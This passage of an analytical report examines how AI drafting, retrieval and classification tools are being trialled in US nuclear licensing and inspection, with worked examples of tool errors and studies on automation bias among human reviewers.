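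Suppose a plant wants to replace a valve that closes in 10 seconds with one that takes 12. The chapter on the valve's system describes the valve's function, but an accident analysis several hundred pages later assumes the valve closes in 10 seconds. If the software retrieves only the description in the system chapter, it may draft a well-cited screening that finds no adverse effect.

The plant could then install the valve without a full evaluation. An NRC reviewer receives any licence application, mistakes included, but the plant's periodic report to the agency normally covers only changes that had a full evaluation. The NRC might therefore never learn of this one unless an inspector happened to pick that screening from the plant's files.

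### Checking one number

In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) tested whether a retrieval tool could help the Farley plant in Alabama apply to run at higher power. They gave the tool 20 documents totaling 6,662 pages. When asked for the design pressure of the containment, the building that has to hold in steam and radioactive material after a pipe breaks, the tool wrongly answered 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure).

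This answer might appear in a draft as "In the worst loss-of-coolant accident, the pressure stays below the containment's design pressure of 55 psig." An engineer would have to do three things to verify it.

**Open the cited source.** The number is there, so someone who only compares the draft with its citation will pass the sentence.

A reviewer has to confirm that the source applies to the plant, and this passage does not apply to Farley. It comes from a generic text for plants of Farley's type, and the 55 is in square brackets, which probably mark a value that each plant must replace with its own. Farley's safety analysis report gives 54 psig and takes precedence.

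The passage that the tool retrieved deals with a loss of coolant. The corresponding statement in Farley's actual application also covers a break in a main steam line, which can raise the containment pressure too. The draft omits the steam line break, and nothing in it would prompt an engineer to look for one. The engineer has to know that it belongs there, then find out whether its analysis still holds at the higher power.

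Even a 1 psi difference could reverse the conclusion. If a new calculation gave a peak of 54.5 psig, the draft would show a small margin although the peak exceeded the design limit.

When Mapes and colleagues reworded the question, the tool gave the correct 54 psig but cited Table 6.2-6, which does not contain the figure, instead of page 6.2-6, which does. In another answer, the tool expanded MSLB, the abbreviation for main steam line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak". When asked directly what MSLB meant, it replied that it did not know, although an ordinary text search would have found the definition. These examples came from a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-small, and Mapes and colleagues chose them to illustrate types of failure, so they do not show how often such failures occur.

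### Idaho's trial of a Microsoft drafting tool

Drafting a whole chapter multiplies this work. Idaho National Laboratory agreed in July 2025 to use a Microsoft tool for safety reports, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). The laboratory tested the tool on a documented safety analysis, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) requires for reactors it authorises itself. This analysis is roughly equivalent to the safety analysis report in an NRC application.

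Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had the tool draft one chapter about an Idaho test facility hosting a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The government cloud limited them to GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They also gave one section of the chapter to two newer models and scored all three drafts out of 5:

| Criterion | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
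|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The Microsoft tool gave the containment's permitted leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the figure in the source is 5,500. Both newer models got it right. This error is easy to catch because anyone who opens the design document will see the correct figure.

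ChatGPT's draft is more troubling in one respect because it scored full marks for factual correctness but did not mention the reactor protection system. A reviewer who verified it sentence by sentence would have found little to correct.

Claude's perfect scores suggest that an outdated model caused much of the trouble. But the scores cover only one section, and the team had no objective standard to score against.

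Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole GPT-4o chapter. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which other reactor types use but this design does not rely on. It also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It omitted some critical facts about the site, partly because the software could not read tables or images in the source documents. Reviewers also found remnants of conversations between the tool's AI agents.

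The retrieval settings affected what the draft left out. When neighbouring chunks did not overlap, the draft did not reliably reach the cooling systems. When the team retrieved only the closest matches, the draft omitted the figures for wind and snow loads. A reviewer of the finished chapter cannot see these settings unless someone records them.

### Where the 50 per cent comes from

The analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time of writing the document by hand, but nobody timed the two methods against each other. The laboratory's test plan, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), had already given the same figure as a potential reduction of up to 50 per cent in both writing and regulatory review. DOE later attributed that potential to "a recent study". The figure is best treated as an expectation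 that some experienced reviewers found plausible for writing. The trial did not test regulatory review.

The plan also proposed stronger checks than the trial used. Independent experts would compare the AI's draft with a safety analysis that DOE had already approved, and DOE staff would carry out a mock review. But the team used a new document format that had no approved examples, and its evaluation did not include a mock review. Comparing the draft with an approved document would have been particularly useful for finding omissions.

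### A chapter in a day

A second DOE project reported a larger time saving. The company Everstar used its tool, Gordian, to turn preliminary safety documents for the same kind of hypothetical reactor into a 208-page chapter of an NRC application. The tool took a day, while a team of people typically needs four to six weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026).

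An expert then checked the chapter for accuracy, consistency and missing information. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the chapter was judged to be what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. Neither account gives the number of errors or the hours the expert spent, so the day covers only the time needed to produce a draft, not a document a company could sign.

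In a hypothetical case where each page contains five claims that need checking, the chapter has 1,040. At 15 minutes per claim for all three steps in the Farley example, verification takes 260 hours. A team of two working for four to six weeks would spend 320 to 480 hours, so the tool would save between about a fifth and almost half of the work. The saving disappears if checking takes about 18 minutes per claim on the four-week estimate, or about 28 on the six-week estimate.

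This slightly understates the tool's value, because a document written by people needs an independent check too. But people who draft a document have already opened the sources, and they have usually noticed the steam line analysis while looking for the number they wanted. Better citations would also shorten the check, helping most with the first step and least with the search for omissions, which depends on what the engineer knows about the plant.

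Gordian reportedly had trouble distinguishing a safety limit, which the plant must not exceed, from the plant's normal operating range. Both numbers may be in the cited document, perhaps on the same page. A reviewer who searches for the number Gordian gave will find it even if it is the wrong one, and has to read the surrounding text to notice the error.

DOE's spokesperson said the chapter was incomplete because the preliminary documents were incomplete, and described the tool's ability to identify missing or inconsistent information as an advantage. This is reasonable, since a draft with "no value available for shutdown margin" is far safer than one with a typical figure in its place. DOE plans an AI reviewing agent, a scoring rubric and a pilot with approved safety analyses, which would test the tool better.

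### Software that looks for omissions

NEI has also tried using AI to check documents rather than write them. In September 2025 Slider and Voelsing announced a six-month pilot with Jensen Hughes, the firm behind Exelon's maintenance rule tool. The software, apparently RegCheckr, identifies the regulatory requirements that apply to a document and assesses how well the text addresses each one.

The software could catch an omission that a sentence-by-sentence review would not, such as a draft that never mentions the reactor protection system. But if it fails to identify a requirement, its report shows no gap there, and a reviewer may take the clean report as evidence that the document is complete. A sensible test would be to remove required passages from old, approved applications and count how many of the omissions the software detects. The pilot's stated aims were to learn about users' comfort,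 adoption, value and costs, but not the miss rate, and NEI's slides predate any results.

### The critics and the developers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in its 2025 report *Fission for Algorithms* that the rush to power data centres was undermining nuclear regulation, and it opposed using generative AI to speed up licensing. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covered a December 2025 talk at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in which a DOE official described a future of AI-run plants. One slide gave an estimate of less than 5 per cent human intervention in normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's head AI scientist, called this "an even more ambitious (and dangerous) use of AI than previously advertised", in comments the institute reproduced under the same title. Khlaaf also took the talk as proof that using generative AI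 in licensing was DOE's strategy and not just a few companies' idea.

Developers reply that people will still make the decisions. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operations even in the long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the IEEE Spectrum article. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), he says the industry is short of engineers and cannot expand as planned unless AI lets each of them do more. DOE likewise describes a process in which experts design, AI speeds up the work and experts validate the results.

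This answers the charge that AI will replace the experts, but not fully the concern that writing a safety analysis is partly how engineers find out whether a design is safe. Idaho's drafting team included no nuclear safety specialists. Sinha Roy and colleagues present this as a benefit because it saved the specialists' time. But it also meant that the specialists first saw the safety argument as finished prose and had to find its gaps without having developed it themselves. A shortage of engineers makes this harder, because the people whose time the tool saves also have to check its drafts.

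Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, proposes automating the next stage as well, with AI agents as intermediaries for routine questions between applicants and the NRC, and projects a 65 per cent cut in time. Dave's analysis of more than 1,200 documents found no blocking issue in 95 per cent of exchanges, but someone would still have to recognise the other 5 per cent. Section 50.9 would apply to the agents' answers, so the applicant would be responsible for any material omission in a reply, even if none of its engineers had read it.

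## The regulator's own review and classification tools

The NRC's reviewers are the next people who could notice an omission that an applicant's engineers overlooked in a drafted application, and they now use language models too. Their main tool is SimplifAI, which finds passages in NRC documents and writes text from them. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) lists it as the agency's first internal AI tool. FedScoop reports that it runs on an OpenAI model and quotes Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, saying that most of the agency's uses of AI are "still at a pilot stage".

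### Sorting a power uprate application

A power uprate allows a reactor to run at a higher power than its current licence permits. The review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 of the NRC's technical branches. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes two versions of SimplifAI, called companions, that help with the review. Each combines a standing instruction to the model, a curated set of documents and a list of ready-made prompts.

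The project manager's companion summarises the plant and the proposed changes, checks whether the application addresses the required elements, and proposes how much review each part needs. One prompt tells the model to put every numbered technical section into one of three bins under the NRC's guidance on graded reviews. The model has to explain each choice and name the criterion it used.

This is easier to verify than an ultrasonic screening tool because the table lists every section with a reason beside it, including those that would get the lightest review. But the reason may rest on the applicant's account. Suppose an application contains the wrong containment design pressure from the Farley example. The model could reasonably propose a light review on the grounds that the section involves little change, and that reason would agree with the application. To find the error, a reviewer would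 have to open the plant's safety analysis report, which is the work a light review is meant to save.

The technical reviewer's companion compares an application with precedents and with the NRC's past requests for additional information. It also extracts relevant parts of the plant's licensing basis and supplies templates for the written evaluation. In September 2025 staff were testing its prompts on live applications.

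A new reviewer could benefit a lot from seeing a question that a retired colleague asked ten years ago. However, a collection of old questions, like an ENIQ qualification, covers only problems that somebody has already thought of. The staff are also reconsidering which of the old questions are still necessary. If they drop one from the collection, the companion will probably no longer show it to reviewers.

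Nakanishi's rule is that the companion "must always be an assistance tool", with a human in the loop. Nakanishi's lessons concern expectations, vetted prompts and well-chosen documents, but include no error rates. The NRC could measure an error rate with fairly little effort by running the sorting prompt on old applications in which reviewers eventually found a serious problem, and counting how often the model puts the relevant section in the lightest bin.

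### Finding human error in event reports

The NRC has published error rates for a much simpler tool. Plants must send the agency a licensee event report after certain events, such as an unplanned shutdown. NRC specialists read these reports for signs of human error and record what they find in a database. Homiack's *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* describes a classifier that would select the reports the specialists need to read.

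The training and test data were 14,533 reports from 1993 to 2017, labelled by whether the specialists had found human factors problems. They had found some in about 32 per cent of the reports. In one example from December 1994, an operator found the right breaker for an emergency pump but dropped the tag meant for it. After picking up the tag, the operator pressed the trip button of a different breaker without checking again.

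Homiack used a method called naive Bayes, which starts with the odds that any report involves human error and multiplies them by a factor for each word. Words such as "crew", "workers" and "briefing" raised the odds, while "weld", "corrosion" and "lightning" lowered them. Suppose "crew" is three times as common in reports with human error, "briefing" four times as common and "corrosion" one-fifth as common. The odds for a report with all three words are

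(0.32 / 0.68) × 3 × 4 × 0.2 = 1.13, or a probability of 53 per cent.

Without the word "briefing", the probability falls to 22 per cent. The method is called naive because it treats the words as independent evidence, although a report that mentions a crew is more likely to also mention a briefing. An advantage is that anyone can list the words behind a score, which is much harder with a large language model.

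Homiack scaled the results to an average year, in which specialists review 137 reports:

| | Flagged for a specialist | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human factors problem | 43 | 2 (misses) | 45 |
| No such problem | 71 (false calls) | 21 | 92 |
| Total | 114 | 23 | 137 |

The detection rate is 43 out of 45, or about 96 per cent. Precision is 38 per cent. Accuracy is 47 per cent, lower than the 67 per cent for a tool that never flagged anything. Homiack deliberately favoured detection, which is sensible when a specialist reads every flagged report.

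The specialists would have 23 fewer reports to read, a saving of 17 per cent. If they skipped 23 at random instead, they would expect to miss seven or eight that involved human error, so the classifier is clearly better than chance. But the saving is modest, about three working days a year at an hour per report.

Homiack calls the number of misses, two, acceptably low. That is reasonable if the NRC only wants to know roughly how common human error is, because a steady undercount of 4 per cent would hardly affect the trend. It would be less reasonable if the misses were concentrated in one kind of error. For example, the model might miss a maintenance mistake that led to a cracked weld if the report mostly describes the metal. The licensee writes the report, so its wording affects whether an NRC specialist reads it. The published error rates are totals and do not show which kinds of human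 error the model misses.

The classifier only separates reports with a human factors problem from those without one. Specialists would still have to reject the 71 reports it flagged by mistake and do the more difficult work of coding the other 43. The NRC's *Coding Scheme for Human Factors* has eight categories, including training, communication, fitness for duty and work planning, with more detailed codes under each.

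As with the condition report labels, the model learns the specialists' habits along with their knowledge. The labels also stop at 2017, so a test on recent reports would show whether changes in wording have made the model perform worse. In September 2025, Homiack was still describing what the model would save if the NRC put it into use, and expected its lessons to shape later research.

An earlier NRC project used similar methods to match incoming event reports with inspection procedures, so that inspectors would receive a list of past events relevant to their next inspection. If a relevant event were left off the list, the omission would be hard to notice, because the inspector would have no particular reason to look for it.

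### A joint method with France and Germany

The event report work is also the American contribution to a project with ASNR, France's nuclear safety authority, and GRS, a German organisation that provides technical expertise on reactor safety. According to the NRC, the three organisations are developing a method for regulators to introduce and evaluate language tools in oversight, and each is contributing a case study. They aim to produce a paper that other regulators and developers can reuse. In November 2026 the NRC still described the paper as future work and gave details of only the American case study.

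Three case studies could be more informative than one if the partners measure errors in the same way. Idaho's tests of its condition report tool showed that a model trained at one utility did worse at another, and the difference between countries is probably larger. French and German reports are written in other languages and follow other reporting rules, so the same method would have to learn from different labels. The most useful result would be a common way to estimate misses among the reports that no expert reads.

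### From approving tools to protecting judgement

In September 2024 the NRC published a plan for complying with the White House budget office's memorandum on government use of AI. Most of it was about which tools staff could use. The current policy is more explicit about human judgement:

| | September 2024 | September 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Human checking | Rules of behaviour for generative AI and a training course | Human judgement "in all agency activities"; AI no substitute for professional judgement |
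| Approval | A board of senior officials could disallow a tool; no waivers of minimum risk practices | Phased introduction, with evaluation before wider use |
| Documentation | Inventory of uses, reviewed twice a year | Inventory with four broad entries |
| Source of tools | Commercial products; no plans for custom AI code | SimplifAI, which Nakanishi says was developed by and for NRC staff |

The 2024 plan also said the NRC would remove any tool that broke the rules. It did not explain how reviewers should verify an AI answer, and it left staff conduct to the rules of behaviour. The plan said the NRC had already developed these, but a year later the NRC listed developing rules for generative AI tools among its tasks for the next 12 months. It may have been working on a new version.

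The newer wording comes from the NRC's September 2025 policy, in which the agency promised safeguards, oversight and human judgement, and from its inventory of AI uses, which rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation. Both statements are sound as principles, but neither specifies whether a reviewer should read the sections that the companion has put in the lightest category.

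The distinction between assisting and deciding also matters under the federal rules. The 2024 memorandum and the one that replaced it in April 2025 both apply their strictest practices only to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, including effects on safety. A companion that only assists a reviewer would normally fall outside that group. But if project managers accepted nearly every bin it proposed, the model would effectively decide how much review each section got, even though a person still approved the table.

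The NRC could find out by recording how often reviewers change a proposed bin, and why. The inventory is too general to show this. Sall told FedScoop that the agency had "rolled up" many uses into the inventory's four entries, and the SimplifAI entry combines licensing, oversight and other regulatory work. To reconstruct a particular review, an investigator would need the prompt, the model version, the retrieved documents, the proposed bins and the reviewer's changes.

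### How much time did AI save?

In June 2026 Sall said that AI was shortening the NRC's licensing reviews. Graham (2026) puts the saving at "months" in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. It is hard to know how much of any saving came from AI, because the NRC changed several other things at about the same time.

A conference poster, NRC's *Efficiency in Action*, lists AI alongside graded reviews, better scheduling and closer monitoring of performance. Some of the savings predate SimplifAI. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff*, by March 2025 the agency was already budgeting 5,500 hours for environmental reviews of licence renewals, 30 per cent less than earlier estimates. Staff have also tried the companions for only a short time. The NRC aims to finish an uprate review in less than 12 months, so few reviews could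 have used the technical companion from start to finish by June 2026.

A fair test would compare similar applications from the same period, some reviewed with the tool and some without, and would count staff hours separately from calendar time. A review might finish three months sooner because questions spent less time in a queue, even though reviewers read just as much. It might also finish sooner because reviewers opened fewer source documents. Calendar time alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and only the second affects the chance of noticing an omission.

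### Fewer people and fixed deadlines

The NRC has strong reasons to work faster. According to the agency, Executive Order 14300 directs it to set deadlines for licensing decisions of no more than 12 months, or 18 months for new reactors. The NRC is also rewriting its rules. A September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) cites 27 separate rulemakings and requests the staff hours spent on each. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

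The American Nuclear Society reported that more than 70 per cent of reactor licensees planned to request power uprates. The NRC had approved 172 since 1977, or between three and four a year. If licensees submitted 60 applications over the next six years, the rate would nearly triple.

The NRC has lost many of the people who would do the reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, also found that the agency had made little use of the powers Congress gave it in 2024 to hire and keep staff. It had paid 18 employees bonuses totaling $335,000, but had not used its powers to hire directly or offer more flexible pay. It had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool that would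 identify the skills it most needs.

NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, "including many senior executives and subject matter experts", and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

The remaining reviewers probably have time to check the companion's sorting of uprate sections. Suppose the model proposes the lightest review for 60 of the 120 technical areas, and a reviewer spends two hours comparing the reason given for each area with the plant's own documents. That takes 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's time, in a review that lasts most of a year.

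Expertise is likely to be scarcer than time. Someone has to know that a change in one area affects another that looks routine, and people often learn this from years of reviews. According to the NRC's inventory, SimplifAI should help capture institutional knowledge and so reduce the risks of staff attrition. It may well do so for knowledge that former employees wrote down. But the agency would then rely on the tool most in the subjects where it has lost the people best able to notice what the tool omits.

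The NRC has also narrowed one of its independent checks. It says its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, now concentrates on "only novel and noteworthy issues". This makes good use of the panel's time if staff identify the novel issues correctly. But if a companion helps to class an unusual section as routine, the committee may not look at it either.

The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* says that automating tasks such as document review will free staff for more valuable oversight, inspection and research. Managers, who also have deadlines to meet, will decide whether any of that time goes to checking the automated work.

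### When applicant and regulator use similar models

The NRC's review protects the public partly because its staff did not write the application. The review is less independent if the applicant and the NRC rely on similar software. Idaho's drafting trial used an OpenAI model through a Microsoft tool, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that Everstar built its drafting tool on Microsoft's Azure platform. SimplifAI also runs on an OpenAI model. The tools use different versions and settings, so they will not make all the same mistakes, but models with similar training may well miss some of the same things.

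The NRC's tools and an applicant's tools may search the same documents. Flanders and Sall say that the NRC has released curated sets of its documents to the public and plans to expand them for internal and external use. This should improve applications, because an applicant can look up the NRC's past questions and answer them in advance. However, a misleading passage in a generic document, such as a design pressure that does not apply to the plant, can cause errors in both tools even if they use unrelated models.

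A second check helps only with what the first one missed, as with two readers of the same eddy current data. Suppose the applicant's tool finds 80 of 100 material gaps in a set of drafts, and the applicant fixes them. An equally good but fully independent tool at the NRC would find 16 of the remaining 20, while an identical one would find none. Real tools would fall in between. The applications are much better than the original drafts in either case, so this is no argument against letting applicants use AI. But when the applicant has already fixed everything that a certain kind of software can find, a similar tool at the NRC will report no gaps whether or not any remain, and a hurried reviewer could easily take the two results as independent confirmation.

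The NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts have warned that one AI system could go wrong in the same way at several reactors. The same reasoning applies to an applicant and its regulator, and even more strongly to Dave's proposal for AI agents to handle routine questions between them, with projected labour savings of up to 77 per cent. If both agents miss a problem, neither will raise it and the exchange will look routine.

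Using a different company's model would help, but less so if both models read the same documents. A better protection would be for a reviewer to list the topics and limiting cases an application should cover before seeing the draft or the companion's summary, and then check whether any are missing. The NRC could also repeat some calculations with its own methods, since a physics code does not share a language model's reading errors.

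The NRC already has an opportunity to test for shared errors. It took part in the trial in which Everstar's tool drafted a 208-page licensing document, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Nuclear News reports that the Department of Energy now wants a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. Such a group could remove known requirements from old applications, run the applicants' and the regulator's tools on the same altered documents, and count the omissions that both sets of tools miss.

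## Whether people catch a tool's mistakes

Every use of machine learning described so far relies on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly in aviation and medicine. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) reviews that work and adds experiments with trainee inspectors. The term automation bias comes from Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using a machine's cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People with this bias accept the tool's answer and stop searching for themselves.

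An error of omission happens when a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an analyst might pass a crack because there is no flag beside it. An error of commission happens when a person follows the tool's wrong advice, even if contrary evidence is available. An engineer who copies the wrong containment pressure from a drafted answer makes this kind of error.

Trust usually grows with use. Each correct output gives people a reason to check the next one a little less, which saves time if the tool is reliable but leaves them least attentive when a rare error occurs. Bertović cites an experiment in which people noticed fewer of a system's failures as its reliability rose from 35 to 95 per cent. The pattern isn't universal. Another team found that people relied too much on aids whether they were 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable.

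Inspectors also get very little feedback that could correct their trust in a tool. If an analyst encounters 20 real flaws a year and the tool catches 95 per cent of them, the analyst has about one chance a year to see it miss something. An analyst who reads only the flagged regions would never see a miss. The Swedish analysts' trust in their screening tool grew within days, roughly as one would expect from this research.

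### Trainee inspectors and seven planted errors

The experiment closest to nuclear inspection was part of research on the disposal of spent nuclear fuel. Bertović, who works at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, simulated software that reads eddy current images of welds. Seventy trainee inspectors each received seven images containing 36 real indications, along with reports that listed and measured them. The trainees believed that software had produced the reports, but Bertović had prepared them and planted seven errors.

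The trainees had the complete images in front of them and instructions to check everything, so this was a full review. Bertović told half of them that the software was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct. This made no measurable difference to how they rated it afterwards. Two trainees seemed to have misunderstood the task, and the results cover the other 68:

| Planted error | Number planted | Average number accepted |
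|---|---:|---:|
| Missed indication | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 |
| Total | 7 | 3.79 |

Bertović describes this as almost half of the errors, though the averages add up to 54 per cent. Every trainee accepted at least one.

On average, the trainees caught 1.25 of the software's three misses, or 42 per cent. They missed 2.06 of the 36 indications in all. The software had also missed 1.75 of these, so the trainees wrongly rejected the other 0.31, or about 1 per cent of the 33 that the reports had listed correctly. Checking still raised the detection rate from 91 to 94 per cent. But the share of correct sizes fell from 94 to 86 per cent, because 71 per cent of the trainees changed at least one size that had been right. Bertović suspects that some of them misunderstood the sizing task.

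Screen recordings of 44 trainees help explain the misses. Trainees who accepted two or three of the misses had zoomed in on fewer indications than those who accepted one or none. All 44 had opened every image, so a plant that recorded only whether an analyst had opened each file would have a complete verification record for each of them.

The experiment has serious limits as evidence about nuclear plants. The trainees had half an hour's training on the task and had never evaluated such data before. The reports were wrong on 18 per cent of the entries, far more than one would expect from a qualified tool, and contained only three planted misses. No group read the images without the reports, so the trainees might have overlooked the same indications anyway.

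Experienced inspectors working without a tool are also a rather unsteady standard of comparison. In *Virtual round robin*, 12 inspectors read the same ultrasonic files. The crack size that each could find 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence, ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 mm. One file contained no flaws, and nobody identified it as flawless. In *Virtual round robin 2*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Siljama (2023) again found marked variation but fewer false calls, perhaps because the inspectors had richer data.

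An obvious next experiment would have qualified analysts check a real screening tool's output and compare them with a group working unaided. The American industry has at least put the subject on the regulator's agenda, as its annual inspection meeting with the NRC on 21 January 2026 had a 20-minute slot for a talk called "Human Factors and AI for NDE".

### A second person and a signature

Bertović also tested whether people relax when they check a colleague's work. Some trainees heard that the previous inspector was very experienced, and the rest heard nothing about the inspector's experience. Bertović expected the first group to accept more of the inspector's errors, but it did not. Both groups found more than the inspector had. The inspector's work contained 13 errors, more than Bertović had intended, and the trainees rated it poorly. They probably worked harder because they could see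 that it was unreliable, and users of a good classifier rarely see such signs.

In a related experiment, trainees put in as much effort when they knew someone would check their work as when they worked alone. Other researchers have found that people make less effort when they expect a check, and Bertović thinks the trainees may have cared more than usual because the task was new and relevant to their careers.

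Adding a second person does not necessarily help when both see the same output. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. This is a reason to keep the two readers apart, as dual analysis of eddy current data is supposed to do. Bertović recommends that the second inspector not know who the first one was or what they found.

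Nuclear rules also assume that someone who signs for a result will take care over it. Stein cites evidence that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, whereas merely complying with a procedure did not protect them in the same way. According to Bertović, however, accountability made a difference to students but not to professional pilots, perhaps because people who choose that profession already feel accountable. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice problems the automation had missed. Qualified inspectors are probably more like pilots than students, so asking them for another signature may not change much.

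### What happened in cockpits and clinics

Some of the clearest evidence of omission comes from a flight simulation with participants who were not pilots. According to Bertović, those with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the events they were supposed to catch, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. In the aided group, 65 per cent followed a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicted it. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots, too, shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

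Breast cancer screening is a closer match for ultrasonic inspection, because the software marks suspicious areas and an expert reads the whole image. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues asked experienced readers to examine 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed 9. Readers using it found significantly fewer of the 20 cancers it had got wrong than readers without it. This is better evidence about omissions than Bertović's experiment because it compares readers with and without the software. However, the two groups came from separate studies, and cancer is rarer among the mammograms a radiologist normally reads than it was in this set.

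Wrong advice can do even more damage. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
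|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated and erred in 30 per cent of the later cases, so the figures don't apply directly to a working clinic. But they make it hard to argue that a qualified expert will overrule a bad suggestion.

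### Why an explanation may not help

Showing people the reasons for a tool's predictions might help them catch its mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) in written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

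Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline. When explanations accompanied them, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different statistically from the drop without explanations. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have alerted a clinician looking for pneumonia.

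Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a picture of which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5 per cent, again not a significant change.

Explanations can still be useful, and a cited source is easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. But software can only explain what it has produced. If an ultrasonic tool misclassifies a crack as ordinary metal, it raises no flag and so gives no explanation.

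### When person and tool do better together

In the same trial, accurate predictions improved the clinicians' performance by 2.9 to 4.4 points. Biased predictions did more harm per case than accurate ones did good, but a plant or hospital would also want to know how often they would occur. When predictions came without explanations, accurate ones added 2.9 points and biased ones took away 11.3, so the effects would cancel out if about one prediction in five came from a biased model. Below that share, average accuracy would still rise. This calculation assumes that people react the same way however rare bad predictions are, which is optimistic if people trust a tool more when it rarely makes errors.

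Stein also reports a 2025 trial in which doctors assessed patients with chest pain. Help from GPT-4, now an old model, raised their accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. In a 2025 study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians did significantly better with a model's suggestions but specialists did not, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

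Better tools do not always produce better decisions, because people also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so the physicians who had it evidently missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

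When a tool gives its suggestion may also affect whether people catch its mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation from 2026, physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient and forming their own ideas, and the study found a sign of overreliance. With many nuclear tools, the analyst or reviewer also often sees the flag, ranking or draft before forming a judgment.

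### How many items are still missed

A simple model shows how these effects combine. It is illustrative, and its values are not measurements from a plant. Suppose there are 100 significant items, such as real cracks. The tool flags a share *s* of them. The reviewer finds a share *h* of those the tool missed, and wrongly dismisses a share *d* of its correct flags. The number lost is

100 × [(1 − *s*)(1 − *h*) + *s* × *d*].

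In the table, *d* is set to 0.02, on the assumption that reviewers dismiss 2 per cent of correct flags. For comparison, a person who works alone and finds 90 per cent of the items misses 10 per cent.

| Tool catches | Review | Share of the tool's misses that the reviewer finds | Items lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | Full, with undiminished attention | 90% | 2.4 |
| 95% | Full, half as effective | 45% | 4.65 |
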